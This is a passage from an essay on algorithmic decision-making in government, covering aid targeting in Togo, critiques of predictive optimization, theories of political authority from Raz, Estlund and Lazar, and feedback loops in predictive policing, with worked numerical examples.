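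Some economists are more enthusiastic. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found a "free lunch" in each, meaning large benefits at no net cost to the government. They concluded that governments should fund much more development and careful evaluation, but did not recommend expanding these programmes immediately.

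### Cash aid in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used prediction only to give people money, whereas bail decisions can put people in jail. In 2020 its government wanted to extend Novissi, its COVID-19 emergency payment programme, to poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes and no time to build one.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed with Togo's government. They used satellite images to help identify the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of mobile phone users there and trained a model to recognise which patterns of phone use went with poverty. The government had enough money to pay 29% of people in these areas, so it paid those the model ranked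 as poorest.

The model missed fewer of the people who needed money during the lockdown than the other methods the government was considering would have. Its error rate was still high, at 53%, but the other methods would have missed between 61% and 68%, and choosing at random would have missed about 70%.

The advantage was fragile, though. When the researchers tested a model or phone data about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, which removed nearly all of the gain over choosing by area. In a simulated national programme, paying agricultural workers did slightly better than using the model. A good household register would have done better still, but Togo did not have one. The researchers' benchmark for who was poor was also partly an estimate, because a phone survey could not record everything a household consumed.

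Many people also dropped out before the model could rank them. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of attempts failed. In a 2018 and 2019 government survey, half of people in rural areas had no phone of their own. Better predictions would not have helped anyone who never heard of the programme or couldn't complete the form.

The Togo case supports premise 2 under favourable conditions. The payments almost certainly helped the people who received them, and a mistake took nothing away from anyone, although a poor family the model missed still went without help. Had the government used the same scores to cut off existing payments, each error would have removed money a family was already living on.

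### Seven objections to predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that cases like these are exceptions. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Strictly, the imaginary benefits office falls outside this definition, because a claim is already fraudulent or honest when the model scores it, but most of the paper's objections still apply.

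The researchers read 387 news articles, academic papers, reports and descriptions of modelling contests, and found 47 possible applications. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were important, the systems were widely used and enough documentation existed. Separately, they compiled seven objections from the research literature. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases.

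| Objection | An example they give | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for a risky defendant can itself make reoffending more likely | Evidence about what the action does |
| The model predicts a stand-in for the real goal | A health programme predicted patients' costs to find those with the greatest medical needs | A better measure of the goal |
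| The training data don't match the people scored | Some courts used a tool trained where violent reoffending was over ten times as common | Recent, local data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had a claimed AUC of at least 0.76, but an outside test found 0.63 | Better models and data, up to a limit |
| Error rates differ between groups | The COMPAS risk tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often | Perfect prediction, or equal underlying rates |
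| People need a way to contest decisions | Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud had no effective recourse | Staff and time, which reduce the savings |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | A proposed kidney transplant score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed younger | Inputs that people cannot or would not change |

Better models help most with the third and fourth objections. They can make the second worse, because they predict the wrong thing more accurately. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients who see doctors often, so allocating care by a perfect forecast of costs would still miss many of those with the greatest needs. Arrests are a similarly imperfect measure of crime, because they also depend on where police patrol.

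The first objection challenges premise 2. Suppose a school has one tutoring place and two students, each with a 60% chance of dropping out. One is failing mathematics and the other is about to move to another city. Both predictions may be right, but tutoring can help only the first student. To choose well, the school needs to know how much tutoring would change each student's chances, and finding that out usually takes an experiment. The effect of the intervention was easier to know in the bail study, because jail plainly stops people from missing court.

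The fifth objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claims each, 400 of them fraudulent in the first and 100 in the second. In both, a model catches 90% of the frauds and a quarter of its flags are correct, so in one sense it treats the districts equally. It flags 1,440 claims in the first district, 1,080 of them honest, and 360 in the second, 270 of them honest. An honest claimant's chance of being flagged is therefore 11% in the first district and under 3% in the second. A better model would lower both percentages, but as long as it makes some mistakes and the fraud rates differ, the office cannot equalise every measure at once.

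Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why a particular system avoids these flaws. That demand seems reasonable before a system takes something away from people. But the evidence doesn't show that most such systems do more harm than the alternatives. The researchers picked the eight cases for their importance, and some of the evidence is circumstantial because companies disclose so little. Many of the objections also apply to officials, who pursue crude targets, make more errors about some groups than others, and can be hard to challenge. In Togo, rejecting the model would have meant choosing recipients by area or occupation and missing more poor people.

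### How far anyone can predict a life

How much predictions could improve depends on the outcome. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. The organizers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

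The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect prediction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only around 5% for the other four outcomes. These models were barely better than a simple formula using four facts about each family.

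In a follow-up, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Some of the error came from models failing to learn patterns that were in the data. The rest would remain even for a perfect model, because the data left out things that mattered or because important events had not happened yet. More capable AI can reduce the first kind of error. It can also use richer records. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model on detailed Danish population records, and it beat simpler ones at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But records made six years before an outcome cannot include an illness or a chance meeting that happens in between.

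These limits matter less for the benefits office, because an investigator can check whether a claim is fraudulent. An office that is unsure about a claim can ask for a payslip. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) analyses this choice mathematically, treating checks on individuals as a complement to prediction. The value of these checks depends on how much uncertainty remains after the best possible prediction. An agency that combines prediction and enforcement in one system to save on checks may be cutting the ones that would have resolved that uncertainty.

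### Better predictions or more places

Even when prediction helps, spending the same money on serving more people may help more. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a number called the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly expanding access / gain from slightly improving prediction

In Perdomo's simplest model, people vary in how much they would benefit from a programme, and the agency serves those with the highest predicted benefit. The ratio is then γ/α, where γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit and α is the share of people the programme can serve. Suppose a tutoring scheme has places for 2% of students and its predictions explain 4% of the variation in benefit. Then γ is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.2/0.02 = 10. The school should buy more places unless they cost more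 than ten times as much as comparable improvements in prediction. The intuition is that helping two students who would both benefit is usually better than working out which one would benefit more.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask the same question about an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need. Suppose an employment office wants to reach the fifth of jobseekers with the worst prospects, has enough staff to interview a fifth of all jobseekers, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. By their formula, it will find about 44% of that group. Doubling its interviews would raise this to about 69%, while raising the model's R² to 0.45, a very large improvement, would raise it to only about 54%.

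They conclude that prediction is most valuable at the "first and last mile". Going from no model to a rough one helps a lot, and so can the final step to near-perfect prediction when the agency can interview exactly as many people as it is looking for. Most real systems are between these two points, where interviewing more people usually helps more than improving the predictions. They found the same pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, although the data did not fit the formula's assumptions.

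In 2012 Wisconsin introduced a system in its public schools that scores students' risk of dropping out, partly to reduce racial gaps in graduation. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe, 2023) examined almost a decade of its use. The system ranked students accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

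They also argued that the state could have targeted help just as well without scoring individuals. Dropout risk was so concentrated in certain schools and districts that knowing where a student was enrolled was nearly enough to target help. This will not be true everywhere. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), earlier work by Shirali and colleagues found that choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Where either condition fails, an agency can send money to the poorest schools and avoid collecting a great deal of personal data.

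All this work on capacity assumes that the agency is providing a benefit. Perdomo explicitly excludes harmful interventions, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. An extra tutoring place for a student who would have graduated anyway is a small waste, but stopping payments to an honest household harms it, so an agency cannot make up for poor predictions by stopping more payments.

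### One score, two powers

The benefits office can work out which uses its score justifies. Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent, B the benefit of acting when it is, and H the harm of acting when it isn't. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

Suppose that catching a fraud does 10 units of good. Sending an honest claimant a letter asking for documents does 1 unit of harm, in worry and time, while wrongly stopping the claimant's money does 20, because the rent may go unpaid. The office flags 1,800 frauds and 4,900 honest households, so about 27% of its flags are right.

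| Action | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold | Result for all 6,700 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 1 | 10 | 9% | 18,000 − 4,900 = +13,100 |
| Stop the payment | 20 | 10 | 67% | 18,000 − 98,000 = −80,000 |

The same score justifies the letter but not the stop, so anyone who calls the model "accurate enough" has to say for which action.

The result depends on the number of units assigned to a wrongful stop. A minister who thinks the number should be only 3 would get a threshold of 23% and could defend stopping all 6,700 payments. The break-even point is about 3.7 units, so the dispute would be about how much a missed rent payment matters.

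The office could also stop only the payments with the highest scores. The 27% is an average, and some flagged claims may have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Stopping 500 of those would catch 400 frauds and hurt 100 honest households, for a net gain of 2,000 units. This works only if claims scored at 80% are fraudulent about 80% of the time, a property called calibration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

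Even then, 67% is too low a threshold if the office could send a letter first. The formula compares stopping the payment with doing nothing, but a letter might catch the same fraud a few weeks later. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit of catching a fraud from 10 units to 8. Compared with sending a letter, stopping the payment at once gains 2 more units when the claimant is dishonest and does 19 more units of harm when the claimant is honest, so it is better only above 19/21, or about 90%. At 75%, stopping the payment would be better than doing nothing, but the office should still send the letter.

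## Whether better decisions give a right to decide

Suppose a benefits office has an AI system that identifies fraud more reliably than any official, gives a missed rent payment the weight the public would want, and sends a letter whenever that would do more good than stopping benefits. Premises 1 and 2 would then be true. Premise 3, that whoever decides better should decide, would still be in dispute, because a claimant could agree that the system is usually right and still ask why she has to accept its decisions.

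Authority can be theoretical or practical. A doctor is a theoretical authority, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something. A practical authority gives people reasons to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). For example, when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it even if they think 60 would be safe. A patient who ignores a good doctor may be foolish but hasn't broken a duty to the doctor. An accurate model resembles the doctor, so a defender of premise 3 has to explain how it could also have practical authority.

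### The case for the better decider

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answers that authority can be a service. People already have reasons to do things, such as paying a fair share towards roads and hospitals, but they are often bad at working out what those reasons require. If a woman would do what her reasons require better by following someone's instructions than by relying on her own judgment, that normally shows that the person has authority over her. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

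The instructions have to rest on reasons the person already has, and they replace her own weighing of those reasons. A taxpayer who recalculated her bill every year, and paid whichever sum seemed fairer, would lose the benefit of having a tax office. This kind of authority varies from person to person. An accountant who never makes mistakes might owe the tax office no deference. Raz also doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

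A system that always calculated the right tax bill would seem to pass Raz's test for nearly everyone. But premise 1 compares the system with officials, while Raz compares an authority with the person who is supposed to obey it. An official has a duty to judge claims correctly and would do so better by following an excellent model, so the model may well have authority over the official. When the office stops a claimant's money, though, it isn't telling her to do something she would otherwise have done badly. Raz's account therefore fits a tax demand much better than a stopped benefit.

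Raz also set a limit, the independence condition, because some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would choose, but he should still choose his own. Similarly, an employment office might know which training course would raise a jobseeker's income most, but she could reasonably prefer another because she likes the work. The condition gives a tax evader less protection, since nobody has a strong interest in deciding for themselves how much tax they owe. One could extend the condition to communities and argue that a country should decide for itself how many honest households it will risk harming to catch a fraud, even if a machine would choose better.

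In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan starts instead from the harm that incompetent rulers do. A defendant has a serious complaint if the jury convicts him without paying attention to the evidence. Brennan argues that everyone has a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith, and that electorates often violate this right. He therefore defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, which might give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

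Michigan's automated fraud findings would easily fail Brennan's standard. His argument less clearly permits replacing adequate officials with an excellent system, because he says that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, without claiming that competence entitles anyone to rule. An official who does the job reasonably well is still competent even if a machine does it much better. A defender of premise 3 would need the stronger principle that people have a right to the best available decision-maker. Courts don't recognise such a right for defendants, who cannot overturn a conviction by showing that a more capable jury was available.

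### "What makes you boss?"

Raz's thesis seems to give authority to too many people. In an example from Stephen Darwall, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a client would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions. The client may be unwise to ignore them, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz could reply that people are free not to pursue wealth, or that the independence condition covers how they invest, but neither reply works for tax, which people aren't free to ignore. A woman whose neighbour is brilliant at tax law would pay more accurately by following his instructions, but she surely has no duty to obey him. Raz would point out that the neighbour can't coordinate millions of taxpayers, which he considered a major source of political authority. Predictive accuracy doesn't provide the ability to coordinate people either. A tax office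 has that ability because people already recognise it and mostly comply.

David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are. He also sees the appeal of premise 3, and writes elsewhere that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens. But he thinks a further principle must connect knowledge with power, and that this principle must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. These exclude crazy and vicious views but include those of people who reasonably doubt that the supposed experts are as wise or well-meaning as they seem.

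In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund used this test against the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted to give more political power to people who understand economics. Estlund argued that if some reasonable citizens could doubt that the economists know best, that is enough to rule this out, even if the economists do know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when true, seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. This is a serious problem, since whoever decides which views count as qualified can largely decide the result. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people too. He thinks bosses can be legitimate, but not because they know best.

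Software changes this dispute in one respect, because a fraud model's accuracy is easier to check than an economist's wisdom about trade policy. Independent investigators can examine a random sample of the model's flags and publish the results. After ten years of excellent results, it might no longer be reasonable to doubt the model's accuracy, but it would still be reasonable to doubt its aims. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. The imaginary system was supposed to weigh a missed rent payment as the public would want, but people disagree about how much it should count, and no record of past fraud can settle that disagreement.

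*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* adapts Brennan's argument to Estlund's test. It argues that reasonable people could reject a procedure that raises the power of experts, but not one that reduces the power of the ignorant. In government, this would support taking decisions away from careless officials, but it would not establish who should make them instead.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues, without using the acceptability test, that an expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the person who obeys, so it fails if obeying brings back a similar problem. Suppose an official follows a model because they are bad at judging claims. If the patterns of fraud change and the model gets worse, the official has to notice, which takes some of the same skill. An agency that relies on a model therefore needs people who can tell when to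 stop relying on it, which means keeping some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

### Rule by algorithm

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), modelled his argument on Estlund's worry about experts. He argued that government by algorithm, which he called "algocracy", threatens to limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Better results would not remove this threat, and might increase it by giving governments a good reason to use systems that few people can follow. A society could resist such systems and lose their benefits, or accommodate them and try to preserve a role for people. Danaher doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

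In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) explains more fully what better results would leave out. He asks what power is for, how people use it and who holds it. At the benefits office, catching fraud is a good purpose, and accurate prediction helps mainly with that. The office must also use its power properly, which depends on things like published rules, similar treatment of similar claims, and a chance for claimants to see the evidence and respond. The right people hold the power if the law gave the decision to this office, but not if a contractor's engineer chose the threshold for stopping payments because nobody else had.

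Lazar thinks the other questions matter because there is always some objection to power over people. It exposes them to wrongful interference, puts them in an unequal relationship, and reduces their control over their common life. Good results can outweigh these objections but don't remove them, so he argues that people have a good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

A government also has to let people find out whether it is meeting these standards. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies only those residents, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of the constables orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. The constable was chosen but can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the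 constable any authority over you. A notice from a government system would also lack authority if no citizen could find out what rule the system had applied or who had approved it.

According to Lazar, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules and data the system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would alter the result, and who is responsible for it. The government doesn't have to explain every calculation inside the model. In 2022 he considered explanations that meet this standard technically possible. In *Lecture I* (2024) he is more pessimistic about the most powerful AI systems, which he calls so inscrutable that it is hard to see how they could meet even basic standards of legitimacy.

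An instrumentalist, who judges institutions only by their results, can reply to both Danaher and Lazar that people are inscrutable too, and that the reasons officials give are often rationalisations. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, think this is the wrong comparison, because government software usually replaces a bureaucracy rather than a lone human mind. Bureaucracies have to give reasons and hear challenges because individual officials are opaque and make mistakes. They describe a system that helped decide which ill people would get a state-funded carer. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no because the person was an amputee. A human reader would have seen at once that this was absurd, but the form had no field for an explanation.

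The example supports Lazar's conditions, but an instrumentalist can also accept reasons and appeals, because they catch errors like this one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that giving reasons also helps to prevent resistance, since even correct decisions seem arbitrary to people who get no reasons for them. By "legitimacy" he means people's belief that power is exercised rightly. An instrumentalist and Lazar could therefore often design the same office. They would disagree only where reasons and appeals had stopped improving the results, and which side one takes there depends on whether one shares Lazar's view of the kind dictator.

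### Must a person decide?

Lazar's conditions seem to leave room for a machine to decide, if people have properly authorised its use and can examine and challenge it. Zeynep Engin and David Hand allow less. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) restates their claim that a government cannot legitimately hand a "non-delegable core" of decisions to an algorithm, however capable. This core covers decisions involving fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. On their view, a person must take part in making these decisions, not just check the result afterwards.

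Engin and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between answerability and accountability. It doesn't depend on people having better judgment, a question they leave open. A system can be answerable because engineers can log and audit what it does, but accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. Engin and colleagues hold that authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a chain of authorisation that ends in an algorithm doesn't reach anyone who can be held accountable. Having a second AI system review the first lengthens the chain without adding such a person.

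But authority can be traced to people even when no person decides the individual case. If software stopped a citizen's payment, the citizen could trace the decision from the software to the agency head who installed it, then to the minister, parliament and the voters. Similarly, drivers have a duty to stop at a red light even though no official decides each time that the light should change, because the duty comes from a law that people made.

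Engin and colleagues reply that the non-delegable core consists of decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules in advance, so the system's designers haven't really decided the new case. Yet ministers already answer for caseworkers' decisions in situations they didn't foresee. A caseworker, unlike an AI system, can refuse an unlawful instruction, explain herself to a court and lose her job. The minister can also supervise her, whereas a minister who can't understand or stop a system only pretends to take responsibility for it. These are good reasons to require a named person who has real control over the system and can reverse its decisions, but they don't show that a person has to make every decision.

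The list of protected decisions may also be too broad. A fine for driving in a bus lane is coercive, but most people would accept a camera issuing it if they could contest it before a person. Engin and colleagues might say that this rule is simple enough to specify in advance, and they leave it to others to draw the boundary in each field. They partly recognise a further problem with their remedy. As a system performs better, people become less able to second-guess it meaningfully and face more pressure to defer to it, so an official would be present at the decision but have no good grounds for changing it.

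The instrumentalist's strongest objection is that keeping officials in charge could harm more people. If officials wrongly detain 300 people a year and a system would wrongly detain 100, leaving officials in charge means 200 more wrongful detentions every year. Engin and colleagues accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest, but reply that this improves the decisions without making anyone more accountable for them. That reply is hard to defend to someone wrongly detained. The objection is especially strong for irreversible decisions, where avoiding mistakes matters most because punishing the official afterwards does nothing for the person harmed.

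### Three cases

Suppose a tax office has a system that secretly identifies in January everyone who will understate their income in April, and it is never wrong. The office could set aside auditors for their returns, but it could not fairly fine these people in January because they have not yet broken any duty. By May, the returns are in and the tax is overdue. Raz's thesis would now support an order to pay, since these people already owe the money and the system calculates the sum more reliably than they do. Estlund's reasonable doubter would have little reason to question the system's accuracy, but might still question the penalties. Lazar would still ask whether a law lets the office act on the forecast and whether the taxpayers can see the evidence.

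Even if a system never made a mistake about who had evaded tax, a hearing could consider whether an illness excuses the person or how large the penalty should be. A forecast of evasion covers neither. An instrumentalist might call the hearing pointless, and would be right if the only question were whether the person had evaded tax. Also, an office can learn that its system is never wrong only by letting people try to prove it wrong.

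A housing department might use a system that correctly judges whether applicants are in urgent need 95% of the time but can't give reasons. Suppose it turns down a woman with two children. The system treats identical applications identically, and its accuracy shows that its choices serve the department's goal, so it isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense. But a second model might also be right 95% of the time and make different mistakes. If the two never erred on the same applicant, they would disagree about 10% of applicants, or 1,000 people in every 10,000. For those people, the result would depend on which model the department happened to buy, and the model's accuracy would not explain why it turned down the ones it did.

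People accept medicines that work for unknown reasons. Lazar replies that trials verify that medicines work, and that patients have reason to trust their doctors, who share their interests. He doubts that governments could run such trials on decisions like bail, but the Dane County trial suggests that he is too pessimistic. Trust and shared interests are harder to supply. A department that saves money by refusing applicants, for example, doesn't share their interests.

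The housing department could solve much of the problem without explaining how the model works. Abiri suggests that where individual explanations aren't feasible, agencies could publish what the system is designed to do, let people contest the result, and give them a reasoned reply. If a person then reviewed the woman's application afresh and gave reasons, she would know what to challenge. Raz and the instrumentalist could accept the system even without this review, if it did better than the alternatives. Estlund's test would probably require a review like this, because a reasonable applicant could doubt a system whose owner gains from rejecting applications.

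Finally, an official whom people can sue or vote out may leave fewer mistakes uncorrected than a more accurate system that nobody can challenge. For example, if the official gets 80 of 1,000 claims wrong and courts correct 50 of those mistakes, 30 remain, whereas a system that gets 40 wrong leaves all 40. On these figures even an instrumentalist should prefer the official. But if people could appeal against the system's decisions and courts corrected the same share of its mistakes, only 15 would remain. The example therefore supports allowing appeals, but gives no reason to keep a less accurate official once people can appeal against the system's decisions too.

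For Lazar, elections matter because the people subject to power are the ones who grant it. Voting out a minister doesn't correct any of the 80 mistakes, and few people vote with housing claims in mind. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. Instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson would say that democracy is justified by its results, so there is nothing further to explain. Even on Lazar's view, voters could keep their control without an official deciding each claim, if the minister who runs the system can lose office over how it treats people.

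### From choosing who gets aid to using force

Premise 4, that whoever should decide should also enforce, conflates having the power to give people duties with being justified in coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two. Some philosophers think that a state may enforce its rules even if nobody has a duty to obey them. It is also possible to have the power to impose a duty without being entitled to enforce it. For example, a commercial arbitrator can decide that one company owes another $50,000, and the company then has a duty to pay, but if it refuses, the other has to ask a court to seize the money.

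Suppose a relief agency has 3,000 food parcels for 10,000 households and the law lets its system choose who gets them. A household the system passes over must accept the result, at least during any appeal, and may not take a parcel by force. The agency's right to decide who gets its parcels does not give it a right to search a family's home, fine them for a false statement or take money from their wages, because the home and the money belong to the family whether or not the agency exists. The agency's skill at finding hungry people was a good reason to let it choose, but it has no bearing on how much force would be proportionate. Estlund makes the more general point that knowing better what someone should do cannot by itself justify coercing them to do it.

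The instrumentalist can fairly answer that aid needs some enforcement. If nobody ever recovered a parcel from a household that lied about its income, more people would lie and fewer parcels would be left for the hungry. But this shows only that somebody should have the power to recover parcels, not that the system choosing the recipients should have it. Most administrations have their own reasons for giving that power to someone else.

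An office that has the right to choose among new applicants still needs a further justification to stop existing payments. Once the law entitles a household to a payment, the office owes the household that money, and stopping the payment is close to taking away something the household owns.

Automation can also increase the enforcement power an agency already lawfully holds. Lazar points out that a penalty weighs more in people's decisions when it is more likely, just as it does when it is harsher. If an office catches one offender in ten and fines those it catches $1,000, offenders lose $100 on average. A system that catches 95% raises this to $950 without changing the law or fining any innocent person. A legislature that chose $1,000 believing most offenders would escape has not agreed to an average penalty nine and a half times as heavy. To keep the average at $100, it would have to cut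 the fine to about $105.

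## How a predictor with powers can make its own forecasts true

An agency would like to check that a model is accurate before giving it any powers, but the powers can change the result of the check. Suppose a housing department forecasts that 500 families will need emergency rooms this winter, and rents 500 rooms. In spring its records show that it housed 500 families. The forecast looks perfect even if 900 families asked for a room, because the department used the same number to predict demand and to decide how many rooms to rent. Nobody planned this, and the forecasting software has no goals.

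### Patrols and crime records

The best-known loop of this kind is in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the records the software uses next.

Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled this with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for the North district and blue for the South. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the district it stands for. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded crimes therefore gets more patrols, and only a patrol can add to the record.

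Suppose first that the two districts have the same amount of crime, so a patrol in either one finds a crime half the time. North starts with 60 recorded crimes and South with 40, perhaps because the police station is in North. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to North and find 30 crimes, while 40 go to South and find 20. The totals are now 90 and 60, so North still has 60% of the recorded crimes. The software correctly forecast that 60% of the crimes found would be in North. Its forecasts will go on being correct, and its data will never show that the districts have the same amount of crime. If each district instead starts with only one recorded crime, chance determines how the patrols are divided. North's share eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

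Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 60% of the time in North and 30% in South, and that each district starts with 50 records. To match the crime rates, the police would send two-thirds of their patrols to North. The table shows the average results if they update the records after every 100 patrols.

| Round | Patrols sent to North | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South | North's share of all records afterwards |
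|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 55% |
| 2 | 55 | 33 | 13 | 59% |
| 3 | 59 | 35 | 12 | 62% |
| 4 | 62 | 37 | 11 | 65% |
| 5 | 65 | 39 | 11 | 67% |

The software sends two-thirds of patrols to North after five rounds and 90% after about 95, and in the long run North's share approaches 100%. Any difference in crime rates eventually has this effect, though a small one takes much longer. South has half as much crime as North, but it almost disappears from the new records because hardly any patrols go there.

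Reports from the public slow the loop, since a burgled household in South will call the police wherever the patrols are. In the model, these reports cannot stop the loop completely. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by counting fewer of the crimes that police find in heavily patrolled places. When a patrol finds a crime, the software adds it to the records with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Suppose North gets 80 of 100 patrols, which find 48 crimes. The software adds a fifth of these, or about 10. South's 20 patrols find 6 crimes, and the software adds four-fifths of them, or about 5. The additions are now in a ratio of 2 to 1, like the crime rates. The correction works only if the police record every search, including those that find nothing.

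### Evidence from police departments

In 2016 Kristian Lum, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac tried this by running an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a commercial policing product, on records from Oakland, California. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere. Surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum's summary for HRDAG, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), describes this as amplifying biases already in the justice system.

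Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found extra crime in the places the algorithm chose. The algorithm recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that this result doesn't depend on knowing where people really use drugs. Even if the police began with representative records, following the algorithm would make the records unrepresentative. PredPol has answered its critics by saying that its software uses no data on race, but the urn model produces a feedback loop without any such data.

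No officer ever followed the Oakland predictions, so the simulation cannot show how strong the loop is in practice. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed where PredPol's software had directed real patrols and found that it disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. The loop could produce this pattern, but so could software that copied old biases without making them worse. The Markup notes that few independent studies exist because the companies have not released their raw data.

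The main evidence on the other side comes from randomised experiments in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* compared arrests under PredPol's predictions with arrests under the ordinary practice of using human analysts, and found no significant difference in the proportions from each racial and ethnic group. PredPol's founders did this research, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A more basic problem is that analysts and software may both send patrols where past records point. If they do, arrests will look similar under both, whether or not the records are distorted. The experiments also did not test what happens after years of retraining the software on the results.

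Patrols can also make a forecast false by deterring crime. In an experiment in Philadelphia, property crime fell when marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, although each area had so little crime that the estimates are uncertain. If the city judged the software by whether the predicted crimes occurred, any crimes the patrols prevented would count as forecasting errors.

Suppose the imaginary benefits office stops payments automatically and records a fraud whenever the household doesn't appeal. If half of the 4,900 wrongly flagged households never appeal, the office will record 1,800 + 2,450 = 4,250 frauds, and the share of flags that seem correct will rise from 27% to 63%. If the office trains its next model on these records, the model will learn to flag the sort of people who don't appeal.

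### Random audits

A random audit avoids this distortion because the model doesn't influence which cases the auditors examine. The office draws claims at random from all 100,000, flagged or not, and fully investigates each one drawn. Every claim has the same chance of selection, so apart from chance variation the sample contains the same proportions of fraud, correct flags and wrong flags as the whole caseload. A sample of 1,000 should include about 67 flagged claims, 18 of them fraudulent, which matches the true rate of 27%.

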